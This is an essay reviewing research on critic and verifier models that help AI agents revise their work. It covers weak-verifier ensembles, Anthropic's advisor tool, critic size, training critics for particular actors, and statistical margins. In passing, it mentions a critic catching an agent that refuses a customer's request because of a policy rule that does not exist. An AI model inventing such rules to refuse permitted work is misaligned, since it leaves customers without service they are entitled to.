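A developer without a strong judge can combine many weak ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Weaver. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them. Some were general models prompted to act as judges, and the others were reward models, which are trained to give answers numerical scores.

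A plain average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Weaver gives more weight to reliable judges, and it estimates their reliability with very few known answers. The software first turns every score into a vote for or against the answer and drops judges of low quality. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, aᵢ the probability that judge i approves a correct answer, and bᵢ the probability that it approves a wrong one. If judges err independently of one another, judges i and j both approve an answer with probability

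π·aᵢ·aⱼ + (1 − π)·bᵢ·bⱼ

Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the votes to measure how often each pair of judges agrees, and they estimate π from the known answers to 1% of the questions. The software then searches for the values of a and b that best fit the votes of all the judges. To rate an answer, it starts with the odds π / (1 − π), then multiplies them by aᵢ / bᵢ for each judge that approves the answer and by (1 − aᵢ) / (1 − bᵢ) for each judge that rejects it.

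For example, suppose that half of the answers are correct. Judge A approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Judges B and C are barely informative, each approving 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If A approves an answer and B and C reject it, the odds that the answer is correct are 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92, or a probability of 66%. A majority vote would have rejected it.

The results, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

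| How the final answer was chosen | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common of 100 answers | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Perfect choice among 100 answers | 81.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver's average slightly exceeded the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, achieved with single answers. So a group of flawed judges can do much better than its members, which is evidence against the claim that good judgement needs one highly capable judge. It is less clearly evidence against the claim about the capability gap, because the largest judges had slightly more parameters than the model whose answers they judged. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and the judges had at most 8 billion parameters. Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most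 common answer, but again the judges were not much smaller than the model that wrote the answers.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a judge of only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's ratings. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance, although a model of that size would probably solve few of the questions itself. But it learned from much larger judges, and it rated answers by the same generator to the same kinds of question, so it may do worse with a different actor.

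Weaver's weakest point is the assumption that judges err independently. Adding judges helped less and less, partly because the judges shared biases on hard questions. Commercial models from different companies share errors too. *The Future of Facts* found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share price about 3.3 times as often as independent errors would imply. If most of the judges accept a strong actor's subtle error, reweighting their votes won't expose it.

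A combined score also doesn't tell the actor which line to change. Critiques can't be averaged the way votes can, so if three critics blame three different steps, someone still has to find out which of them is right. Weaver also only chooses among existing answers, whereas a good critique could lead the actor to a new one. On a hard set of competition problems where few of the candidate answers were correct, Weaver had trouble selecting a correct one. A developer might still use a combined score to decide which answers to send to a critic or whether to keep a revision.

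### Commercial tools with a stronger adviser

At least one developer has built a critic stronger than the actor into its products. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, consult the more capable Opus when it needs help with a task it is carrying out. Opus reads the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but takes no actions itself.

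Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, requires the adviser to be at least as capable as the working model, and the software rejects weaker advisers. Anthropic applies the same rule in Claude Code, its coding agent. The rule reflects what the company expects to be useful to customers rather than an experimental result, and the documentation gives no scores for weaker advisers.

Anthropic tested weaker models with and without advice from Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Haiku 4.5 solved 19.7% of 1,266 problems alone and 41.2% with advice. Haiku with advice scored 29% below Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but cost 85% less. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing software in nine programming languages, advice raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. The adviser's effect is hard to isolate in this second comparison,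 because Sonnet reasoned before answering only when it worked alone and received special coding instructions only when it had an adviser.

According to Anthropic, the benefit of advice shrinks as the working model's ability approaches the adviser's. A test of reminders fits this pattern. A short reminder to models that had not yet asked for advice raised pass rates by about 7 points for Haiku 4.5, made no measurable difference for Sonnet and slightly lowered pass rates for Opus. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Opus already asked for advice about as often as it should, so a reminder could only make it ask too often. On tasks where the working model would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later to ask, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the adviser had little to read so early.

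Anthropic's suggested instructions for the working model also assume a capable adviser. They tell the model to give the advice serious weight and to depart from it only if a step fails in practice or direct evidence contradicts it. The model should not treat passing its own test as proof that the advice is wrong. Such deference should raise the recovery rate when the adviser is strong, but it could make the actor give up correct work when the adviser is weak.

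None of these comparisons separates the effect of criticism from the effect of transferring knowledge. An adviser that returns a plan may be doing the hardest part of the task itself, and the same may be true of Claude Opus 4.6 when researchers use it as a critic of smaller coding agents. The measurements show that a stronger model can raise a weaker one's success rate, but not whether a weaker critic could have helped Opus.

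## The view that the actor's ability to use criticism matters most

A critique improves a response only if the actor carries it out. Some researchers conclude that the same critique helps an actor that can act on it more than one that can't. If they are right, how strong a critic should be depends on the actor.

### The case for the actor

Suppose two critics comment on a flawed proof. One writes "prove this by induction on the number of vertices", and the other writes "you have not checked the case of a single vertex". The first comment helps more if the actor is good at induction, because it leads to a complete proof. If the actor can't manage an induction, the second helps more, because the actor can at least check one case.

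This claim goes further than saying that good actors benefit more from criticism. A critic has to suit its actor only if the best critique differs from one actor to another. Otherwise, a developer could build one excellent critic and use it for every actor.

If the actor's ability to use criticism limits revision, the actor should fall short even when the critic knows the answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers, and full solutions where they existed, and had it criticise wrong answers by five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in a critique. The actors could revise up to ten times, but all of them levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best actors stopped 15 to 25 points short on AIME problems and 3 to 8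 points short on GPQA. Another model classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved on four of the tests. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to take up clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and on whether Claude reasoned at length.

GPQA questions have four options, so an actor that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. When the only feedback was that the answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick reached just 85.9% after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues found that actors often kept returning to the same one or two options.

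Some of these failures may have little to do with using criticism. No actor exceeded 20% on an unfamiliar form of multiplication, which suggests that they couldn't do the task. The critiques also mattered. Detailed ones raised Maverick's score on AIME to 73.3%, about 27 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

### Changing one model at a time

Kim and colleagues compared the two roles directly on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a test of writing. In one set of comparisons they replaced a smaller critic with a larger one and kept the draft and the actor the same. In the other they kept the draft and the critique and had a larger model do the revising. Automated judges scored the quality of the critique, adherence and the text itself. The table gives the average change in each score on a ten-point scale:

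| Draft by | Change | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Critic from 8B to 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critic from 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | Critic from 8B to 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Critic from 8B to 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Critic from 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reviser from 4B to 32B | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
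| Qwen3-8B | Reviser from 8B to 32B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reviser from 3B to 70B | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reviser from 8B to 70B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated higher, but the revisions improved only slightly. Increasing the reviser's size by the same amount improved them more. For Qwen3-8B's drafts, replacing an 8B critic with a 32B one added 0.09 points, and then replacing the 8B reviser with a 32B one added another 0.31, about three-quarters of the total gain. For Llama-3.1-8B's drafts, the larger reviser accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

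Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to adherence, but their results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B followed the larger critic's advice less fully but improved slightly more. Adherence tends to fall as the number of suggested changes rises, and an actor that makes five of ten suggested changes may improve its text more than one that makes all of three.

### Critiques that ask for too much

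One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic suggested changes that the actor, Qwen3-8B, could make one at a time, such as adding a former rival or a confidant, linking calligraphy to freedom and showing at the end how the hero's journey affected other people. The actor added a rival, gave the mentor a larger part and had the villagers adopt the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace.

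The 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The actor added a few symbols and one subtler exchange. It didn't connect the rival to the climax or give the community a part in the ending, and much of the dialogue was still didactic. The judge rated the 32B critique higher than the 8B critique, at 9.00 against 8.33, but adherence was 3.50 for the 32B critique and 8.75 for the 8B critique.

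Kim and colleagues call this a reachability gap, meaning that the critique requires changes the actor cannot make. Sometimes the actor lacks access to information rather than skill. In another case, the larger critic's feedback called for a report on quantum computing to cite recent studies by name, but the actor had no way to look them up.

They chose four such cases because the larger critic scored higher and the actor followed it less, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. They also compare the revisions by adherence to the critique rather than by quality, so the story that departed further from its critique may still have been better.

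### Whether stronger actors gain more from critiques

A 70B model may improve a 3B model's story whatever the critique says, simply because it writes better. To separate the two effects, let G(a, c) be the gain when reviser a has critique c, and G(a, 0) the gain when it revises without one. The value of the critique to that reviser is

V(a) = G(a, c) − G(a, 0)

The view predicts that V is larger for the stronger reviser. Kim and colleagues measured the difference in G(a, c), which also includes the difference in G(a, 0). Separating the two differences would require a no-critique condition at each reviser size, but they ran one only for Qwen3-8B, in a later experiment. Their result therefore shows that stronger revisers produce better revisions, but not whether they benefit more from critiques.

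Two other groups included the missing condition, with feedback that was close to ideal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in 2,000 answers by OpenAI's o3. They had Qwen3-8B and the more capable Gemini 3 Flash revise the answers using feedback that explained how to correct the error, then repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from chatbot users. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met them all. Each model had five attempts, with feedback that named the requirements the last attempt had missed.

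In the table, the last column is the additional share solved with feedback divided by the share left unsolved without it. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Actor | Unsolved without feedback | Additional share solved with feedback | Proportion of unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 51 | 32 | 62 |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 9 | 68 |
| User complaints | Qwen3-8B | 74 | 27 | 36 |
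| User complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 19 | 63 |
| Checklists | Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 29 | 29 |
| Checklists | Llama-3.1-70B | 95 | 65 | 68 |
| Checklists | Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 59 | 63 |

With feedback, the smallest actor in each test solved the lowest proportion of the problems left unsolved without it, which supports the view. But the value of feedback also depends on how many problems are left to solve. Gemini 3 Flash corrected most of the planted errors without help, so feedback raised its score much less than Qwen3-8B's. On the checklist problems, almost every answer failed without feedback, and the larger actors gained far more.

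Larger actors may also need less detailed advice. In a smaller sample of the planted errors, when feedback named the problem but not the solution, Gemini 3 Flash kept about 70% of the benefit of full instructions and Qwen3-8B kept about half. This fits Jin and colleagues' premise that a capable actor can work from a general direction.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. On the user complaints, the automated judge agreed poorly with a human annotator about which problems the models had resolved. The checklist score exaggerates differences between models, because one missed requirement fails the whole answer. The 8B and 70B Llama models had final scores of roughly 30% and 70%, which they would get by meeting each requirement 89% and 96% of the time if the ten requirements were independent.

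The best evidence that using criticism is a separate ability comes from comparing models of different families. GPT-5 passed 27.5% of the checklists on its first attempt and 79.0% after four rounds of feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started at 8.4% but reached 93.3%. A model that scores higher than another on its own can therefore score lower after feedback. However, Lee and colleagues limited how long the models could reason, which may have lowered GPT-5's scores.

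### Critiques written by smaller models

The feedback in those tests came from people or from models that knew what was wrong, and real critics are less reliable. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them with five Llama actors on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. They also had every actor revise without a critique. GPT-4 then compared each revision with the first draft, and a tie counted as half a win. The table averages the results for the five trained critics:

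| Actor | Revision preferred, no critique (%) | Revision preferred, trained critics (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 58.7 | 72.4 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.4 | 80.4 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 72.2 | 80.1 | 7.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.2 | 80.5 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 87.5 | 91.4 | 3.9 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the better results of stronger actors mainly to their being better at interpreting critiques and following instructions. But scores without a critique rise even faster as actors get stronger, so the critiques added least for the strongest actor. This is partly because that actor already scored 87.5% without a critique, which left little room for improvement. For every actor, the critiques closed between 27% and 33% of the gap between its original score and 100%, so by this measure strong and weak actors made about equal use of them.

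Before training, the same five critics helped LLaMA-2-7B but harmed LLaMA-3-70B, whose revisions scored 5 to 16 points lower than those it made without a critique. The stronger actor's greater skill at following advice didn't protect it from poor advice. This result fits the view that critics must improve as actors do better than the view that the actor's ability to use criticism matters most. All of these actors are far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

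People's opinions of critiques were a poor guide to their effect on revisions. Three evaluators compared critiques from one of the trained 8B critics with critiques from LLaMA-3-70B. They preferred the 8B critic's critiques in 66% of cases and the 70B model's in 15.5%. The gap was much smaller when they compared the revisions that LLaMA-2-7B made from these critiques. They preferred the revisions based on the 8B critic's critiques in 43% of cases and those based on the 70B model's in 23.5%.

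### Training a critic for a particular actor

If good-looking critiques don't reliably lead to good revisions, a developer can reward the critic for the revisions instead. Yu and colleagues had the actor write five revisions for each critique and defined the critique's utility, U, as the share that a judge preferred to the draft, with ties counting as half. Training moves the critic from its original probabilities p towards

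p*(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(U(c) / β)

with β = 0.1. If one critique has a utility of 0.9 and another 0.7, the first becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to the second as it was before.

This reward credits a critique whenever the revision is better, even if the actor ignored the advice and improved something else. Kim and colleagues designed TAISCORE, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, to avoid this. One round of their training trains the critic and then the actor:

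1. The actor writes a draft, and the critic writes four critiques of it.
2. The actor revises the same draft four times, once for each critique.
3. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It scores whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether the text still fits the task.
4. The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. This score is the TAISCORE and the critic's only reward.
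5. Reinforcement learning makes critiques with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
6. The updated critic comments on new drafts, and the actor revises them. The judge, now without the critiques, picks out revisions that are better than their drafts.
7. Preference optimisation trains the actor to favour those revisions over the drafts when it sees only the task.

In step 5, each critique counts according to its distance from the average of its group:

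A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the values of A are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The four revisions share a draft and an actor, so the differences in score come from the critiques and from chance in the revising and judging.

The alternating version has three rounds, each with 2,000 tasks for the critic and 2,000 pairs of texts for the actor. In the single-stage version, the critic and then the actor train once on the combined amount. The next table gives WritingBench scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B after training on revisions prompted by different critics. The model wrote its test answers without a critic.

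| Critic used in training the actor | Score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None (actor before training) | 72.33 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 75.41 | +3.08 |
| 8B, rewarded for critique quality | 75.18 | +2.85 |
| 8B, rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 | +3.30 |
| 8B, TAISCORE with Llama-3.2-3B as actor | 74.62 | +2.29 |
| 8B, TAISCORE with Qwen3-4B as actor | 75.08 | +2.75 |
| 8B, TAISCORE with Qwen3-8B as actor | 75.96 | +3.63 |
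| 8B, TAISCORE, alternating training | 76.72 | +4.39 |

The 8B critic trained for the matching actor beat the untrained 120B critic by 0.55 points. The advantage was larger when the untrained actor revised its drafts using their critiques. The 8B critic raised the score by 2.78 points and the 120B critic by 1.49. When people compared the two trained actors on 50 writing tasks, they preferred the one trained with the 8B critic on 35 tasks and the other on 7.

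The 120B model supplied every reward during training, so the 8B critic learned from the larger model's judgement. The result therefore doesn't show that a small critic can do without a large model. Checking whether the revision followed the critique added little, since TAISCORE beat the reward for better revisions by only 0.33 points.

The matching experiment is the most direct test of whether critics need to suit their actors. All three critics started from the same small model and had the same amount of training, but only the one trained with the actor it later advised did better than the untrained 120B model; the other two did worse. However, that actor, Qwen3-8B, is probably also the most capable of the three training actors, and practising with a better actor might produce a better critic for any actor. Using the same three critics to train Llama-3.2-3B would help to settle this, because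 the critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B should do best if matching matters.

Alternating the training added 0.76 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the critic adapting as the actor changes. However, the actor's later training examples also came from its own improved drafts, while single-stage training used only the original actor's drafts. Training the actor for three rounds with a fixed critic would show how much the newer drafts contributed.

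### Training actors to use critiques

An actor can also learn to use criticism better. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied agents in three simulated environments, for online shopping, school science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting. At each step the actor proposed five actions, the critic commented on each, and the actor then decided what to do. Both were Llama-3-8B models, and the critic had learned from critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to a correct sequence of actions.

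The untrained actor averaged 12.65 out of 100 without the critic and 61.44 with it. Fine-tuning on expert examples raised the actor's score without the critic to 51.66, but its score with the critic only to 62.21. On the shopping tasks, the fine-tuned actor did slightly worse with the critic than without it. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the actor less able to use critiques. The critic may also have had less to add, since both it and the fine-tuned actor had learned from expert solutions.

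Yang and colleagues then trained the actor on examples of critiques followed by the improved actions, taken from successful runs. After three rounds, it averaged 74.20 with the same critic, so the critiques had contained useful advice that the fine-tuned actor had not been using. In a test of the first round, leaving out these examples cut the average from 68.50 to 50.37, though part of that drop may come from having fewer examples of good actions. The science scores should also be read with caution, because some of the training tasks came from that environment's test set.

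Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained the critic and the actor together, rewarding both when the revised answer was correct. Their method, Bi-NAC, also accounts for how the actor will adapt to the critic's advice. Formally, the critic's weights φ maximise the reward the actor would earn with θ*(φ), the best actor weights for that critic. In practice, the training program adds a term that compares the current actor with this ideal one.

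They tested Llama-3.2-1B models on 500 mathematics problems. The first-attempt scores below are the final scores minus the reported gains:

| Critic | Actor | First attempt (%) | After revision (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 25.8 | 35.4 | 9.6 |
| Fixed general advice | Trained | 32.2 | 39.6 | 7.4 |
| Trained | Untrained | 29.2 | 38.0 | 8.8 |
| Trained | Trained, without the added term | 32.2 | 41.8 | 9.6 |
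| Trained | Trained, full Bi-NAC | 35.2 | 46.6 | 11.4 |

In Singh and colleagues' experiment, joint training mostly made the actor better at mathematics, and the evidence that it also made the actor better at using criticism is weak. They take the final scores as evidence that critic and actor must learn together, but 9.4 of the 11.2 points by which full Bi-NAC beats the untrained pair were already present in the first attempts. Only 1.8 points came from a larger gain after the critique, and even that difference could be noise, since the two rows with an untrained actor should have the same first-attempt score but differ by 3.4 points.

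## Whether critiques become more useful as the critic grows

Suppose a developer keeps the actor fixed and measures how much critiques from larger and larger critics improve its revisions. If weak critics suffice, a small critic should provide most of the improvement. If critics must become more capable as actors do, the improvement should keep growing at least until the critic is as capable as the actor. If the actor's ability to use criticism matters most, the critic's size should make little difference. Nearly constant improvement across critic sizes would fit the first and third views, while a steep increase would support the second.

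### Critics that check an agent against rules

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services ran this experiment with agents that talk to customers (*Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, 2026). They are not the team that wrote *Feedback Friction*. The actor was a frozen Claude 4 Sonnet, which is now well behind the strongest models, and the critics had no special training.

The first of their two tests, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. The actor talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and must follow the company's written policies. It succeeds if the final records are correct. The second test, UserBench, simulates travel planning. The user reveals preferences gradually, and the actor recommends one option for each of two parts of a trip, such as a flight and an apartment. The cheapest option that meets every preference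 earns 1 point, any other option that meets them all earns 0.8, and a wrong one earns nothing.

On τ-bench, the software calls the critic only when the actor is about to change a record, for example by cancelling a flight. On UserBench, it calls the critic only when the actor is about to make a recommendation. The critic sees the proposed action, the conversation, and the policies or travel options. It checks whether the action breaks a rule or preference, and whether the actor is refusing something because of a rule that doesn't exist. The actor can then revise the action once before the software carries it out. In one airline conversation, the actor was about to use a travel certificate for a $61 refund. A critic with extra training objected that the policy forbids this, and the actor sent the money to the customer's gift card instead.

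Without a critic, the actor succeeded in 50.4% of airline runs and 69.6% of shop runs, and it scored 32.8 out of 100 on UserBench. The table gives the gains in points:

| Critic | Airline | Shop | τ-bench average | UserBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +2.4 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.4 | +4.0 | +3.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.6 | +7.0 | +5.3 | +6.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (same model as the actor) | −1.2 | +3.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

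Within the Qwen family, larger critics mostly helped more. Jiang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen critic in five settings, three of which were UserBench's difficulty levels. Of the ten steps up in size, eight raised the score, one left it unchanged and one lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. But even the smallest critic helped in all five settings, as Jin and colleagues' view would predict. The Qwen models are probably weaker than Claude at these tasks, but Jiang and colleagues did not test them as actors, so the capability gap is unknown.

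These tests also suit small critics because the policies are in the prompt, so they can find many errors by comparing the action with a written rule. A critic of a mathematical proof or a computer program has to work out for itself what is correct.

### How much could be due to chance

Jiang and colleagues ran each of 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks five times, for a total of 825 runs with each critic. The actor succeeded in 526 runs without a critic, 541 with Claude as critic, 547 with the 4B critic, 555 with the 8B critic and 575 with the 32B critic. Claude and the 4B critic, the two least helpful, were only six runs apart.

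The standard error of a success rate p over n runs is about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 3.2 points for the airline and 1.9 for the shop. A gain is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is larger, at about 4.5 and 2.7 points. For the average of the two domains it is

½ · √(4.5² + 2.7²) ≈ 2.6 points

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 5 points either way. The 32B critic's gain of 5.3 points only just exceeds it, and the other gains on τ-bench fall well within it.

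This estimate is rough because the formula treats all runs as independent. Some tasks are easy or hard every time, so repeating the experiment on the same tasks would probably give more stable results than the formula implies. A new set of tasks could still change the result, since a critic may help with some kinds of tasks and not others.

UserBench is larger, with 255 tasks of two recommendations each. The same method gives a margin of about 3 to 4 points, depending on how closely the two recommendations in a conversation succeed or fail together. The gains from the 8B and 32B critics clearly exceed this margin, but those from the 4B critic and Claude do not. The 32B critic's lead of 4.5 points over Claude is also probably real, but its lead of 0.9 points over the 8B critic could easily be chance.

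### The critic that equalled the actor

Claude was the least helpful critic on both tests, although it did slightly better than the 4B critic in the shop and at one level of UserBench. Jiang and colleagues reasonably conclude that strong generative ability does not automatically make a model a better supervisor. But Claude differs from the Qwen models in family and training as well as size, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the capability gap. It therefore doesn't show that an equal critic is worse than a weaker one.

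One possible explanation is that Claude misreads a policy in the same way when it acts and when it criticises. Another is that the prompt suited the Qwen models better. Jiang and colleagues also had Claude criticise itself at the same points in the conversation, but with worked examples of good critiques in its prompt. The gain was 3.4 points instead of 1.5 on UserBench, and 1.3 instead of 1.0 on τ-bench. These differences are within the margins of error, but they are a reason not to treat the original figures as the limit of what Claude could do as its own critic.

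In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B write and revise answers, using critics from the same model family that ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. (This Yang is not the first author of *The Lighthouse of Language*.) They report that larger critics gave marginal gains over smaller ones. The largest critic was the same model as the actor, so the results show no sign that self-criticism is a handicap.

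A direct test would use Qwen3-32B as the actor on τ-bench and UserBench with the same four critics. If Qwen3-32B then became the least helpful critic and Claude one of the best, the reason would probably be that critics help less when they are the same model as the actor. If Claude stayed last, the reason would more likely be Claude itself or the prompt.

### A critic with one fiftieth of the parameters

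Yang and colleagues tested the widest range of critic sizes, on five tasks: scheduling meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, making programs faster and writing a missing sentence in a story. They also varied the sizes of the drafting model and the reviser, one at a time.

The table's first column gives the gain from adding a 0.6B critic when Qwen3-32B does the revising, averaged over drafts by Qwen models of six sizes. The other two columns give the difference between the best and worst results when only the critic changes and when only the reviser changes. The figures are percentage points, except for story sentences, which GPT-4 scored on a separate scale.

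| Task | 0.6B critic compared with none | Range across Qwen critics | Range across Gemma critics | Range across Qwen revisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting schedules | 9.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| News summaries | 4.6 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.0 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Faster programs | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Story sentences | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that performance is largely insensitive to the critic's size. That is true on every task when compared with the effect of the reviser's size, and it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that larger critics barely improved revisions of writing. But an effect of 8 or 9 points is not small in itself, and it is more than the 32B critic added to Claude's average score on either of Jiang and colleagues' tests. For news summaries, the choice of critic made more difference than using the 0.6B critic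 instead of none.

Chance also widens the ranges, because each one compares the best of several results with the worst. If six critics were equally good, but switching from one to another changed the outcome of one task in five at random, the best and worst scores over 500 tasks would still differ by about 3.6 points on average. The 4-point range for faster programs could therefore be entirely due to chance, but the 9-point range for meeting schedules probably could not.

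To find out why size mattered so little, Yang and colleagues graded samples of critiques by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the 0.6B critic's critiques were not misleading, compared with 70% of the 32B critic's. The larger critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors. For example, one draft schedule gave Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and put Nancy at 10:50, although she was free only from 11:15. The small critic noticed only the first error, while the large critic noticed both.

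The example also suggests why an incomplete critique can be enough. Once the reviser extends Ronald's meeting to 10:45, it has to reconsider Nancy's time anyway, and a capable reviser may then see that she isn't free. This supports Jin and colleagues' premise that an actor can work out the rest once a critic points it in the right direction.

The study's design may hide some of the benefit of a large critic. Yang and colleagues limited the meeting problems to five people and the puzzles to ten cells, because even their largest model struggled with harder ones. They also capped each output at 700 tokens, so a large critic could not reason at length before commenting. Harder tasks and longer reasoning might widen the difference between large and small critics.

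### Coding agents and a much stronger critic

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, tested critics of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by editing the program's code. The critic read the agent's trajectory every five or ten actions and gave general guidance without writing code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the two agents that they paired with every untrained critic:

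| Critic | Qwen3-32B as agent | Qwen3-Next-80B as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 10.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8 | 38.2 |

Doubling the critic from 4 to 8 billion parameters changed almost nothing, whereas using Opus as the critic added about 18 points for both agents. Anyone who tested only the two small critics would have concluded that the critic's size doesn't matter, so an experiment's conclusion can depend on the range of critics it includes.

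The Opus result is strong evidence that a better critic can help a frozen actor far more than a weak one does. The same agents made good use of Opus's advice, which counts against the idea that they were simply unable to use criticism. But Opus is far more capable than the agents it advised and comes from another model family, and no critic in the comparison was only slightly stronger than the actor. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gain would have levelled off once the critic equalled the actor.

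The critic's size made a more consistent difference after training. When Gandhi and colleagues trained both small critics on critiques by Opus, the 8B critic did better than the 4B critic with all six agents, by 0.2 to 3.2 points and 1.8 on average. The six comparisons are not independent, because the same two critics advised every agent on the same problems. Gandhi and colleagues also reported the better of two results for each pairing of critic and agent, one with critiques every five actions and the other every ten, which adds some noise to small differences.

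The two Qwen agents gained less from the untrained 4B and 8B critics than Claude did in customer service. This fits the argument that some errors take knowledge to find. A 4B model can compare a refund with a written policy, but a coding agent that has misunderstood a bug needs a critic that understands the program better. The pattern did not hold for every coding agent. Across the six, the untrained 4B critic's effect ranged from a loss of 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B to a gain of 8.2 points for GLM-4.7-Flash. With the critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 70% of runs instead of 36%, so part of its gain may come from finishing more often. The coding and customer-service experiments also differ in their actors, their prompts and how often the critic commented.

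### A larger predictor that predicted no better

People sometimes cite Vasudev and colleagues' critic, which only estimated the probability that an agent would fail, as an argument for small critics. They measured its accuracy by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the critic rates a randomly chosen step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

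The 0.6B critic reached 0.936. A 14B critic with the same training settings reached 0.905, and the best of four 14B versions reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the larger models' lower scores to overfitting on narrow training data, which came from only 158 tasks in two benchmarks. The four 14B versions offer some support for this explanation. Of two trained at the same learning rate, the one with about four times as many trainable weights scored 0.752, compared with 0.927 for the other.

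The difference between 0.936 and 0.927 is too small to show that the smaller model was better. The test contained 1,372 steps, but they came from only 21 tasks, and steps from the same task resemble each other. Which critic did better also depended on the agent. With identical settings, the 14B critic was slightly better at predicting failures by Qwen3-8B and worse at predicting failures by the two other agents. Training both sizes on many more kinds of task would test the explanation. If it is right, the larger model should then match or outperform the smaller one.

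Vasudev and colleagues used only the 0.6B model to intervene in agents' work, so their comparison tests prediction and doesn't show whether a larger critic would write better critiques. They estimated that, with their simple interventions, a perfect predictor that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success on one set of questions by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent.

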